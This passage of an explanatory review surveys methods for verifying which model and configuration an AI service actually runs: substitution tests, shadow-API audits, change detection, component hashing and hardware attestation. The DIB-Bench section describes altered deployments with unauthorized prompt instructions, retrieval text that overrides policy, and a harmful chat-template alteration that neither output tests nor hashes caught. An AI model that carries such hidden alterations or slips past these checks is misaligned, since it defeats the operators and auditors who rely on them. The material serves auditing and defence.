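**Counting the outliers.** The tester then counts the answers whose score is still above 3.

**Setting the threshold.** Some legitimate configurations produce more outliers than others, so the tester generates answers from the reference copy under 16 to 19 of them, varying the temperature, sampling cutoffs, penalties, system prompt and precision of the weights. For each configuration, the tester simulates audits and finds the number of outliers that 95% of them don't exceed. The threshold is the largest of these numbers. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two models in the study, it was 7, so an endpoint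 failed if more than 7 of its 200 answers were outliers.

### False alarms and missed substitutions

Mei and colleagues measured false alarms on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B-it. They simulated substitution by mixing reference answers with real API answers from other models. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and were generated with fixed settings, while long ones had up to 400 tokens and were generated with each host's default settings. The power figures are for 200 requests, 10% of them substituted.

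| Claimed model and answers | Highest false-alarm rate | Power against the closest substitute | Power against other substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 3.5% | 33% or 42%, depending on the host | 73% to 100% |
| Qwen, long | 0.2% | 69% or 0%, depending on the host | 99% to 100% |
| Gemma, short | 0.3% | 89% | 99% to 100% |
| Gemma, long | 6.9% | 100% | 100% |

For Qwen, the closest substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same size. API-TAIL detected it in 69% of audits with long answers when an outside host served it, but never detected it when the developer's own platform did. Doubling the requests to 400 made no difference, and replacing a quarter of the answers raised the detection rate to only 7%. Mei and colleagues don't explain the difference between hosts, but the model was nominally the same on both, so the platform's settings may have hidden the substitution.

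A host would save little money by replacing a model with an older one of the same size. But this substitution could easily happen by accident, for example if a forgotten server kept running the previous release and received a tenth of the traffic.

API-TAIL looks like a real advance in detecting partial substitution in general. Adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests, given the same range of legitimate configurations and the same number of API requests, had no power to detect the closest substitutes when answers were short. Mei and colleagues adapted both tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be valuable. An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU.

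Repeating the audit raises the chance of a false alarm. If a company audits the endpoint every week at the 6.9% false-alarm rate, and the audits are independent, it has about a 98% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Repetition also raises the chance of catching a substitute. Five independent audits, each with a power of 33%, have an 86% chance of catching it at least once. It would be sensible to treat the first alarm as a reason to run a larger test.

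### What counts as legitimate

API-TAIL's low false-alarm rates depend on which configurations the tester accepts as honest. When Mei and colleagues removed the penalty settings from their list, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers. They had included those settings because they had found in an earlier study that this endpoint applies a penalty. The test might wrongly flag an honest host that uses a setting nobody had anticipated.

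The honest group also excluded ten endpoints because they used 4-bit weights, documented an added system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. Neither exclusion nor an alarm from the test shows that a host was dishonest. One host openly documented its added prompt, yet the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. The test flagged the excluded Gemma endpoints in 2% to 53% of audits with long answers.

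The list of legitimate configurations includes lower-precision weights, so API-TAIL can pass a quantized copy of the claimed model. Gao and colleagues built their test partly to catch such copies. Which test is better depends on the customer's purpose. If the company with the support agent only wants to know whether it gets the model family and release it pays for, it can reasonably ignore precision. If it evaluated the agent on full-precision weights and wants to show that the same system is in production, a pass from API-TAIL isn't enough.

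### Shadow APIs

The studies so far mostly simulate cheating. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for actual cheating where it seemed likely, among shadow APIs. These are unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in places where the developers don't sell it. Zhang and colleagues found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers, so readers of those papers can't be certain which model produced the results.

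Between September and December 2025, they audited three of the services, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. They tested eight models at each service, for a total of 24 endpoints. They compared each endpoint with the developer's official API, so this kind of test doesn't require the model's weights.

The main tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with stored fingerprints of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a model other than the one they advertised. Three more matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from the official version's. One service charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o mini, and its answers matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

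A fingerprint match to the wrong model is good evidence of a problem but weaker evidence of which model is running. On two services, LLMmap matched the model offered as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, another small model. But accuracy on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics test, was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official API's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a swap should have lowered accuracy much more. The services may have been running a stronger model that LLMmap misidentified as GLM-4-9B.

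Researchers estimated the error rates of LLMmap and the MMD test on six endpoints they set up themselves. Three were honest, meaning they served the model they claimed to, and three served a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 3% of decisions and missed 5% of the substitutions. The MMD test wrongly flagged 5% and missed 19%. All three substitutes were models that LLMmap could recognize, so it may do worse with unfamiliar ones.

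The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are the most relevant to a company that wants to rely on an earlier evaluation. The fingerprint matched at all three services, but accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was 84% through the official API and about 37% through each shadow API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may be running the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. If so, the official benchmark score doesn't describe what customers get, even though the name and weights are correct.

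Price didn't predict accuracy either. The audit covers only three of the 17 services over a few months, so the 46% isn't an estimate for the whole market, and it is even weaker evidence about official resellers. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their evidence doesn't show what the operators intended.

### Closed models and their own past

For a shadow API that sells GPT-5, the official API can serve as the reference. Outsiders have no reference for the official API, because OpenAI doesn't publish the weights. They can still compare its current answers with its earlier ones, if the terms of service allow this. Gao and colleagues suggested using their test this way, with samples from two different dates.

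*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to be cheap enough for frequent checks. It requests a single token of output and records the log-probabilities returned with it. Because these vary a little between calls even if nothing has changed, the method compares averages over many calls. It can detect a change as small as one step of further training, and Chauvin and colleagues put its cost at a thousandth of that of existing methods. It only works with APIs that return log-probabilities.

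A second method needs only the text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. They call these border inputs. A model gives each token $i$ an internal score $z_i$ and chooses it with probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. If two tokens are tied for the top score, each appears half the time. Now suppose an update raises one of the two scores by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need around 300,000 answers to detect the difference reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, its share rises to more than 99.99%. Ten identical answers in a row would then be strong evidence of a change, because a tied pair would produce them only about once in 500 attempts.

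If one token is clearly ahead, a low temperature has the opposite effect. The model gives the same answer before and after a small update, and the tester learns nothing. The method therefore starts with a search:

1. The tester sends many random prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature the API allows.
2. Any prompt that produces more than one answer counts as a border input.
3. The tester samples these prompts more often and stores the answers as a baseline.
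4. Later, the tester sends the same prompts again and compares the answers with the baseline.

Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. On most of the APIs, they needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find border inputs. They report that the method is about as accurate as methods that use log-probabilities and costs a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

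The method can detect any change that affects the answers, including a new system prompt, a different chip or an updated compiler. This is useful because even a small change to the system prompt can matter. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, ran with altered system prompts after bad updates or actions by rogue employees. But an alarm doesn't show what changed or whether the model got worse, and a customer who reran every evaluation after each alarm might spend a lot of time checking harmless maintenance changes. The customer also needs to control the temperature, which some providers restrict.

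If the support agent's company had used the method, storing a baseline during Monday's evaluation and repeating the prompts just before Tuesday's noon promotion, it would probably have noticed that the alias had moved to a new snapshot. It could then have delayed the promotion to evaluate the new snapshot.

A baseline from Wednesday could only show whether the API had changed since then, and the company would already have been using an unevaluated model for a day. Outsiders who want to check a developer's published safety results have the same problem, because they usually get access to a model only after the developer has tested it. A developer could help by publishing border inputs and the evaluated snapshot's answers to them alongside its system card. Outsiders would still have to trust that the answers came from that snapshot, and a match wouldn't rule out changes that leave those answers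 the same.

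## Comparing component hashes with output tests

Border inputs can reveal very small changes to a system, but only changes that affect the answers to those inputs. A component's hash changes with any edit to the component, even one that leaves every answer the same. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches by altering one component of a deployment at a time, then checking whether the outputs still passed an evaluation and whether the component hashes still matched.

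### Six altered deployments

The benchmark DIB-Bench treats a deployed agent as six components: the model, the system prompt, the tools, the retrieval setup, the agent's software dependencies, and a postprocessor that edits the model's text before the user sees it. A manifest lists the expected hash of each component. The researchers compared these hashes with those of the running components and failed the deployment if any differed.

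The experiment tested the original deployment and six altered versions on 120 invented tasks, such as applying a policy, choosing a tool and keeping a secret. It used three pairs of models with three random seeds per pair, giving 7 × 120 × 9 = 7,560 scored examples. Each pair consisted of a declared model and a smaller Qwen2.5 model as its substitute. The declared models were Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

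The table shows the percentage of outputs that four evaluators accepted. Two of them apply fixed rules, and the other two are language models acting as judges.

| Altered component | What changed | Standard rules | Strict rules | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 97.6 | 85.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Model | A substitute answers | 95.2 | 72.4 | 92.9 | 98.6 |
| System prompt | Someone adds an unauthorized instruction | 95.3 | 81.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
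| Tools | A restricted tool appears safe | 92.7 | 82.9 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Retrieval | The policy or documents contain overriding text | 89.0 | 67.0 | 87.7 | 94.6 |
| Dependencies | The description of the runtime software differs | 97.4 | 85.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Postprocessor | It modifies the finished text | 61.9 | 49.6 | 62.3 | 77.4 |
| Mean of the six | | 88.6 | 73.1 | 89.3 | 94.1 |

The hash comparison passed every original deployment and failed every altered one. The mismatch was always in the component the researchers had changed, so the comparison also located the change, which a failed output test usually doesn't do.

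Mean acceptance of the altered systems rose from 88.6% under the standard rules to 94.1% under GPT-5-nano, the strongest judge. Nearly half of that rise comes from the postprocessor. The language models also accepted the original system more often, so the gap in acceptance between original and altered systems better measures how well an evaluator tells them apart. That gap was slightly larger under Qwen3-8B than under the standard rules (10.6 points against 9.0), and only GPT-5-nano had a smaller one (5.6 points). The claim that stronger judges are worse at telling the systems apart therefore rests largely on one small model, which the researchers ran at minimal reasoning effort. I conclude only that a more capable judge didn't help here.

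Evaluators noticed an alteration mainly when a task tested the behavior that the alteration changed. Under the standard rules, acceptance fell to 0% on the tasks about secrets when the postprocessor was altered, and the system with altered tools passed only 64% of the tool-selection tasks. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with a 1.5-billion-parameter one lowered acceptance to 85.6% under the standard rules and 38.3% under the strict ones. But in the Llama pair, the substitute scored higher than the declared model (100% versus 92.8%), so a team that watched only for falling scores would have missed the substitution.

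Su and colleagues used invented tasks and deployed no model with more than 20 billion parameters, which limits how far these numbers apply elsewhere. They repeated parts of the study on public benchmarks, with similar results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original system solved 27.7% and the altered systems 27.6% on average. On 16 banking tasks for agents, the system with the altered prompt completed eight and the original completed seven, but 16 tasks are too few to show much. The 1.5-billion-parameter substitute completed four, which is consistent with the pattern that outputs reveal a large loss of ability. No test combined several alterations.

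### Why a better judge of answers can miss a change

A grader decides whether an answer is acceptable, and different systems can give acceptable answers. Suppose the support agent must reply "APPROVE" or "DENY", and a substitute model writes "Yes, this customer should get a refund." A strict rule rejects the reply because of its format and so happens to catch the substitution, while a good judge accepts it because the answer is correct. In DIB-Bench, acceptance of the substitute models fell from 95.2% under the standard rules to 72.4% under the strict ones because the smaller models broke the required format more often.

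*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports tests of seven language models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording came from scoring methods that rejected correct answers in unexpected phrasing. Using a language model as the judge substantially reduced the variation in scores. Such a judge measures ability better, but it also ignores differences in phrasing that might have revealed a changed system.

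Asking the judge to look for changes didn't help either. When Su and colleagues told GPT-5-nano to flag outputs that seemed to come from a system departing from its declared policy, it flagged 54.0% of the original system's outputs and 52.6% of those from the system with the altered prompt.

Graders suit this purpose less well than the tests for commercial APIs, because graders score each answer against the task, while the API tests compare answers with a reference. Even a simple baseline would have helped in DIB-Bench. A team that knew the original system scored 85.4% under the strict rules could have set the pass mark at 84%, and five of the six altered systems would then have failed on their pooled scores. The researchers tried pass marks of 70%, 80% and 90%. The margin at 84% is thin, since the system with altered tools scored 82.9%, but the result suggests that comparing a system with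 its own past scores is more useful than comparing it with a fixed standard.

### Fingerprinting the model

Su and colleagues included one test of identity, modeled on LLMmap, the fingerprinting tool that Zhang and colleagues used on shadow APIs. With 40 probe questions, it picked the right model out of three 76.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Two models gave byte-identical outputs on 37.5% of the probes, even though one was more than four times the size of the other. The researchers conclude that fingerprinting covers only one of the six components and is limited even for that one.

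The output-test baseline is weak. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports more than 95% accuracy in identifying which of 42 model versions is running, using only eight questions, although its models and test conditions were different. The two models here gave identical outputs on 15 of 40 probes (37.5%) but differed on the other 25, so a tester who combines the probes can still tell the models apart.

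LLMmap misses the other five components partly by design. Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions that a model answers consistently under different system prompts, sampling settings and retrieval methods. Other tests are designed to detect the differences that LLMmap ignores. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 288,000 responses from four model families to test whether a prompt's owner could recognize a stolen copy. The choice of system prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in outputs on average, from 1.7% on a multiple-choice benchmark to 42.9% on GSM8K.

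When the model stayed the same, the test scored a reworded copy of a prompt as closer to the original than an unrelated prompt was in 87.6% of comparisons. It could probably reveal that someone had replaced the support agent's instructions entirely. But on a task with short answers, adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone reduced the share of correct comparisons from 97.8% to 54.7%, close to guessing.

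An output test that covers only one of the six components can still be useful if the customer can't hash that component. The company with the support agent can hash its own code, instructions and tool definitions, and use an output test for the model behind the API.

### How much any output test can learn

Su and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to graders, fingerprints and every other test that uses only outputs. Let $A$ be the original system and $B$ the altered one. For a question $x$, the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(A(x),B(x))$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems assign to any set of answers. If one says "yes" to a refund 90% of the time and the other 70%, the distance is 0.2. The output shift is the average distance over the distribution $D$ from which the tester draws questions:

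$$\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{TV}(A(x),B(x))\big].$$

For any test that uses $N$ independent questions and answers,

$$\big|\Pr[\text{flag}\mid B]-\Pr[\text{flag}\mid A]\big|\le N\varepsilon.$$

The left side, called the distinguishing advantage, is the difference between the test's power and its false-alarm rate.

Suppose the altered agent answers one question in 2,000 differently and all others as before. Then $\varepsilon=0.0005$, and a test with 200 questions has an advantage of at most $200\times0.0005=0.1$. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, its power can't exceed 15%. The chance that at least one of the 200 answers differs is about 9.5%. When none does, the tester has the same answers the original system would have given, so even a perfect judge can't detect the change from them.

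If $\varepsilon=0$, the test flags the altered system exactly as often as the original, so its advantage is zero for any number of questions $N$.

For larger shifts, a matching result shows that detection is possible. If $\varepsilon>0$, some test can tell the two systems apart with an error rate of at most $\delta$ using

$$N\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

samples. The next table compares the two results for an error rate of 5%, which requires an advantage of at least 0.9.

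| Output shift ε | Fewer samples than this can't be enough | This many samples are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 185 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 2,952 |
| 0.0005 | 1,800 | 29.5 million |

An ordinary test can therefore easily detect the change in the refund example. For very small shifts, the two results differ widely, and the number of samples needed depends on the kind of change. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) restates a standard result that this number is proportional to $1/H^2$, where $H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. $H^2$ always lies between $\varepsilon^2$ and $2\varepsilon$.

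Two changes that each shift an answer's probability by 0.0005 can require very different numbers of test questions. If the altered agent gives an answer that the original never gives, and does so once in 2,000 questions, a tester needs about 6,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the alteration only raises the share of "yes" answers from 50% to 50.05%, the tester needs around 11 million. These calculations also assume that the tester knows which answers to count. A tester who doesn't know what changed may need more.

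The theorem assumes a fixed distribution of questions, but a tester can often choose the questions. For the border input in the earlier example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 increases the shift from 0.0025 to nearly 0.5. Chauvin and colleagues prove that on such inputs the signal from almost any small change grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. A few border inputs may therefore clearly reveal a change that 200 ordinary questions would almost certainly miss.

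A small shift in answers to the test questions also doesn't show how much the system's outputs changed on other inputs. Su and colleagues altered a component in a way that left the system's decisions on the ordinary tasks unchanged but caused harmful outputs on inputs the tests didn't include. The component's hash revealed the change.

They present this as a real case of $\varepsilon=0$, but their evidence doesn't quite establish that. No decision changed in 120 tasks, but the true share of changed decisions could still be as high as 2.5% at 95% confidence. The theorem's shift also includes differences in wording, which can occur even when two systems make the same decision. A test that examined the exact text, or used borderline inputs, might have detected the alteration. The case is still strong evidence against relying on test scores, because the scores are what an approver usually sees.

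### What the manifest leaves out

The hash comparison had a perfect record because the researchers altered only components whose hashes they compared. They checked this with four further changes to a system running Qwen2.5-7B, using 120 tasks for each change.

| Change | In the manifest? | Hash comparison | Effect on the 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0 to 0.7 | No | Match | 33.3% of outputs changed |
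| Instruction added through the chat template | No | Match | 77.5% of outputs changed |
| System prompt reworded | Yes | Mismatch | No decision changed |
| Minor update to a dependency | Yes | Mismatch | No decision changed |

A hash comparison can detect changes only in the components the manifest covers. When Su and colleagues put a harmful alteration like the earlier one in the chat template, neither the ordinary tests nor the hash comparison detected it. They recommend that evaluation reports list the components the manifest covers and the behaviors the tests examine.

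A setting can come from more than one place, so deciding to include it isn't enough. vLLM's *OpenAI compatible server* explains that the server normally takes its default sampling settings from a file in the model's repository, but a launch option turns this off. According to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, an operator can also specify a chat template at launch to replace the one that comes with the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Another option, off by default, allows each request to include its own template. A team that hashed only the model's files could therefore find a match even though the server used a different template. The team should hash the values the server has loaded and log any that a request can override.

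Published component lists suggest how much a manifest might omit. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers 97,940 models on Hugging Face and reports that 39% of the lists included datasets and 25% included hyperparameters. These fields may describe how a model was trained rather than how it runs, so the figures are only a rough guide to gaps in a deployment's manifest.

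### Harmless edits and costly ones

The mismatches for the reworded prompt and the updated dependency are a drawback of using hashes. A team that corrects spelling in its instructions every week gets an alarm every week, and may start approving mismatches without reading them. I think Su and colleagues are right to describe a mismatch as a change for someone to review, because a harmless edit and a harmful one can look alike until someone tests them.

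Their rewording changed no decisions, but other rewordings have had large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which Sclar and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. The tests with language-model judges suggest that rigid scoring may account for part of such gaps. But a refund program that accepts only one exact reply is just as rigid, so a company using one would see a real loss of accuracy in production.

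Software updates can also affect results. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) identifies the inference engine, the program that runs the model, as a source of variation in evaluation results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measures how accuracy varies across 12 runtime configurations, even when the model always chooses the most probable token. It notes that users often can't control the hardware. A manifest of file hashes wouldn't show a change of chip unless the team also recorded the hardware.

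When a hash doesn't match, it is sensible to rerun the tests most relevant to the changed component. For a classifier, evaluators could use Balachandran's method of counting disagreements between the old and new versions to approve a harmless edit without labeling any answers.

### Who writes the observed manifest

DIB-Bench also assumes that the observed manifest is accurate. The researchers controlled the deployments and recorded the hashes themselves, but in practice the company that operates a system may write the manifest. It can hide a substitution by copying the expected hashes into the manifest, and the comparison will pass. Su and colleagues say that hashes can settle the case of $\varepsilon=0$ "with zero samples", but this is true only if the manifest describes what is running.

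An honest operator can also produce an inaccurate manifest. Gavrilov and Ylli's servers kept their old settings after someone edited the central file, so a manifest built from that file would have described settings that no server was using.

Output tests provide a partial check on the manifest. The instruction in the chat template changed 77.5% of the outputs but none of the hashes. A tester who had stored the original answers and reran three tasks chosen at random would have had about a 99% chance of seeing a difference. On a commercial API, where outputs vary slightly even when the provider is serving the stated model, the tester would need a statistical comparison instead of an exact one.

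This check misses an alteration if the manifest is false and the test outputs don't change. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't cover forged manifests. They propose that reports state whether each hash came from the operator's declaration, a signed build record, or hardware attestation, which doesn't depend on the operator's word alone.

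## Hardware attestation of the running system

With hardware attestation, a chip in the server records hashes of the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the operator can't extract. A customer can then check the signature instead of relying on the operator's manifest, but has to trust the company that made the chip.

Attestation is part of confidential computing, in which software runs in a protected part of a machine called a trusted execution environment (TEE) or enclave. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that the cloud company's administrators can't read or alter it. Companies mostly use enclaves to keep data secret, but the signed hashes from attestation can also identify a running system.

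### How a client comes to refuse a server

Suppose the host runs the support agent's model in an enclave, and the company that operates the agent wants to connect only to the model version it evaluated.

1. As the server starts, it hashes each program before running it. The chip combines each hash with the value already in a register.
2. The enclave generates a pair of encryption keys. The chip signs the register's value together with the enclave's public key.
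3. The host or an auditor publishes the register value that each approved release should produce.
4. The client checks the signature and looks for the value in the published list. If the value is there, the client encrypts its request with the enclave's public key. Otherwise it sends nothing.

In the usual design, the chip updates the register in step 1 by computing

$$r_{\text{new}}=H(r_{\text{old}}\,\|\,h),$$

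where $h$ is the next program's hash, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two values. Software can add to the register but can't set it. If someone replaces the operating system, the final value changes, and no program that loads later can restore the old one.

The public key in step 2 stops the host from showing the client one server's attestation and sending the request to another, because only the attested enclave can decrypt the request.

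Model weights are often too large for the start-up image, but the enclave's software can hash them when they arrive and include the hash in a signed statement. Given that statement, the client would have refused the new snapshot on Tuesday morning. The check runs at every connection, so it would also detect an alias that moves months after the last promotion.

The client must decide which entries on the list to accept. If it accepts every release the host has ever approved, a forgotten server still running an old version will pass the check. A company that wants the evaluated version has to accept only that version's value.

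The owner of a model can use the same check to protect the model's weights. In slides for a confidential computing summit, Russinovich (2026) shows an attestation service examining the chip's evidence and a secret manager releasing keys only if the result satisfies a policy. If the weights are encrypted, a server running unapproved software can't decrypt them. Google Cloud sells a service that checks the evidence and signs the result. A customer who uses it to check machines on Google's own cloud relies on Google for both the machine and the check.

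### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac while keeping users' data private, even from Apple. To make that privacy promise verifiable, Apple has to let researchers confirm that the production software is the software they inspected.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers, called nodes, built around Apple's own chips. A node runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that node. The Secure Enclave, a security processor, loads the list of permitted code, and nobody can change the list while the node is running. Administrators have no remote shell, and the node can't compile new code. Model files get the same integrity protection as the code.

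Apple publishes measurements of all the code to a public log, and it can't remove entries without being detected. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks that a node's attested measurements match a release in the log. It encrypts the request only for nodes that pass, so a node running unlisted software can't read it.

Apple may publish the software itself later than its measurement. It promises to publish each production image within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant software update becomes available, whichever is sooner. An iPhone can therefore use a release that no outside researcher has examined. If researchers later find a fault, the log will still contain evidence that Apple approved the release.

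According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, outsiders can download the compiled programs, test the log's consistency, and run a lightly modified node in a virtual machine on a Mac, where they can debug its software. Apple has released the source code of some components, including the program on the user's device that enforces the attestation check. Apple also offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code on a node.

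| Question | What outsiders can examine | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a genuine node? | A certificate for keys held in its security processor | Apple's inspection of the hardware and control of the keys |
| Which code is it running? | The attested measurement and the public log | The chip's report |
| What does the code do? | Binaries and some source code | That the binaries match the source code |
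| How good is the model? | Answers from the service; demonstration models on a Mac | Apple's own evaluations of the production model |

Apple takes detailed images of each node's components during manufacturing and checks the node again at the data center, where an unaffiliated observer monitors the process. Users can't repeat either inspection. The security company Trail of Bits argues in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple also makes the device that determines whether to connect.

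PCC therefore protects users better against an intruder or a careless administrator than against Apple itself. It still makes it harder for Apple to deceive users about the software it runs. Apple would have to put that software's measurement in the public log, subvert its own chips or keys, or weaken the check on users' devices, and each of these leaves evidence that researchers could find.

Researchers still have trouble establishing what the approved software does. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, presenting *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), report that PCC's builds aren't reproducible, so outsiders can't compile the source code and get the same bytes as Apple. They have to analyze binaries, and Apple has stripped out the names that would make these easier to read. PCC also has no interface for outside programs, which rules out ordinary independent benchmarking, so the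 researchers built and released their own benchmarking framework. Outsiders still have to rely on output tests to check the model itself, even though the server is attested.

### Confidential AI on other companies' hardware

In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending PCC to Google Cloud. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes this as PCC's first use outside Apple's data centers. The new system uses NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved.

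The extension reduces dependence on any one chip maker. Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak users' data if compromised. It also keeps a public-style, append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the system to make a substituted machine easier to detect. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026), Patil and Lagar-Cavilla add that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the software underneath the enclaves. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview, so a review from early in that period might not describe the finished system.

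Google's Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models on the company's TPU chips. For the first release, Google cited an external auditor's validation of the design. NCC Group (2025) describes a review that included 21 person-days on the architecture and 20 on cryptography, including attestation between Google's front-end services and the component that serves the model. Another 44 went to selected parts such as the relay that hides users' addresses. Such a review can find design faults that a client would never notice, but it can't identify the server that answers a later request.

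The hardware is also becoming available to other companies. In *Verifiable, private AI* (23 June 2026), Lugani and Narjala announced more confidential-computing products on Google Cloud. Anthropic has published a paper on confidential inference that distinguishes the model's owner, the user who supplies data, and the company providing the computers. This distinction matters for the support agent, whose model may come from one company and run on another's machines.

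AI developers have their own reason to adopt the technology, because an enclave can protect weights from theft as well as prompts from snooping. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* makes this argument and predicts with about 70% confidence that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. If they do, customers could identify the software that serves them but would still need a signed record linking that software to an evaluation.

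### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to create this link when the developer won't reveal its weights and the auditor won't reveal its test questions. Neither has to trust the other or the company whose computers they use.

The audit has four steps:

1. An enclave starts from a public software image and attests to that image and a new public key.
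2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation separately. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test program and questions.
3. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model's code nor the test program can interfere with the measurements.
4. The enclave hashes the model and the test materials. It publishes the overall result in a signed statement that contains those hashes.

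When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave downloads the audit statement and includes it in its own attestation. The developer loads the model into this enclave, which hashes it and shuts down if the hash doesn't match that of the audited model. For every answer, the enclave signs a receipt that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

Such receipts would help the auditor decide whether every conversation in March ran on the documented model. The company could keep a signed receipt for every call and compare the number of receipts with the number of calls at its gateway. A call without a receipt would need an explanation. Schnabl and colleagues also point out that the system guards against ordinary mistakes, such as mixing up audit results or deploying the wrong version.

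A prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It stored the weights at 4 bits each because of memory limits, and the enclave had no GPU.

| Measure | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 CPU cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
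| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

An audit that processed 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that the audit costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but by their own prices that figure is for CPUs without an enclave. With the enclave, it costs about 48 times as much. Most of the overhead comes from using CPUs, and they expect a version on suitable GPUs to cost as little as five times the ordinary price. They had to leave that version for later work, and the technology they considered couldn't protect a model spread over several GPUs.

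The design also allows the audited model to differ from the served one. If the full model doesn't fit in the audit enclave, another enclave compresses it and signs a statement with the hashes of both versions. The developer can then audit the compressed copy and serve the original. Schnabl and colleagues treat the result as a valid approximation. The signed statement proves that the compressed copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. The strict identity claim requires the audit to use the same file as production.

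Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells this kind of technology, proposes a similar "verifiable clean room". The developer brings its inference harness as well as its weights, which is sensible because the harness greatly changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. An auditor should also compare the hash of that harness with the hash of the harness in production.

### What the signature leaves out

If the support agent's model runs in an enclave while its refund service, document store and search tool run elsewhere, the attestation doesn't cover those three. The enclave could hash every document it receives and put the hashes in the receipt, which would show an auditor what the model read. But if staff edit the store every day, most of those hashes will differ from the ones in the evaluation, and the auditor will still have to decide whether the changes matter. A remote tool needs its own attestation,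 and even then its database can change between calls.

The measurement can also omit settings if a server fetches them after it starts, as Gavrilov and Ylli's servers did. Apple's security guide has an appendix on services that use settings people can update at runtime, according to a copy of its contents list at ConductAtlas. It is unclear from the title whether any of these settings could affect a model's answers. For any attested service, an auditor has to ask which settings the register or a signed statement includes, as with an incomplete manifest.

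A measurement describes software as it loads, so an intruder who later exploits a bug may change what the program does without changing the register. Apple's ban on new code and remote shells reduces this risk, and a developer can stop approving a release after someone discovers a vulnerability.

The chip maker could issue false attestations or make a flawed chip. In the Nitro prototype, Amazon supplies both the protected hardware and the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware so that each reader can choose which attestation to trust. This makes the result more reliable, but it also increases the risk of a leak, because a single broken enclave can expose the model or the test questions. Attackers with physical access to a machine may also defeat its protections, and Apple includes such attackers in its threat model.

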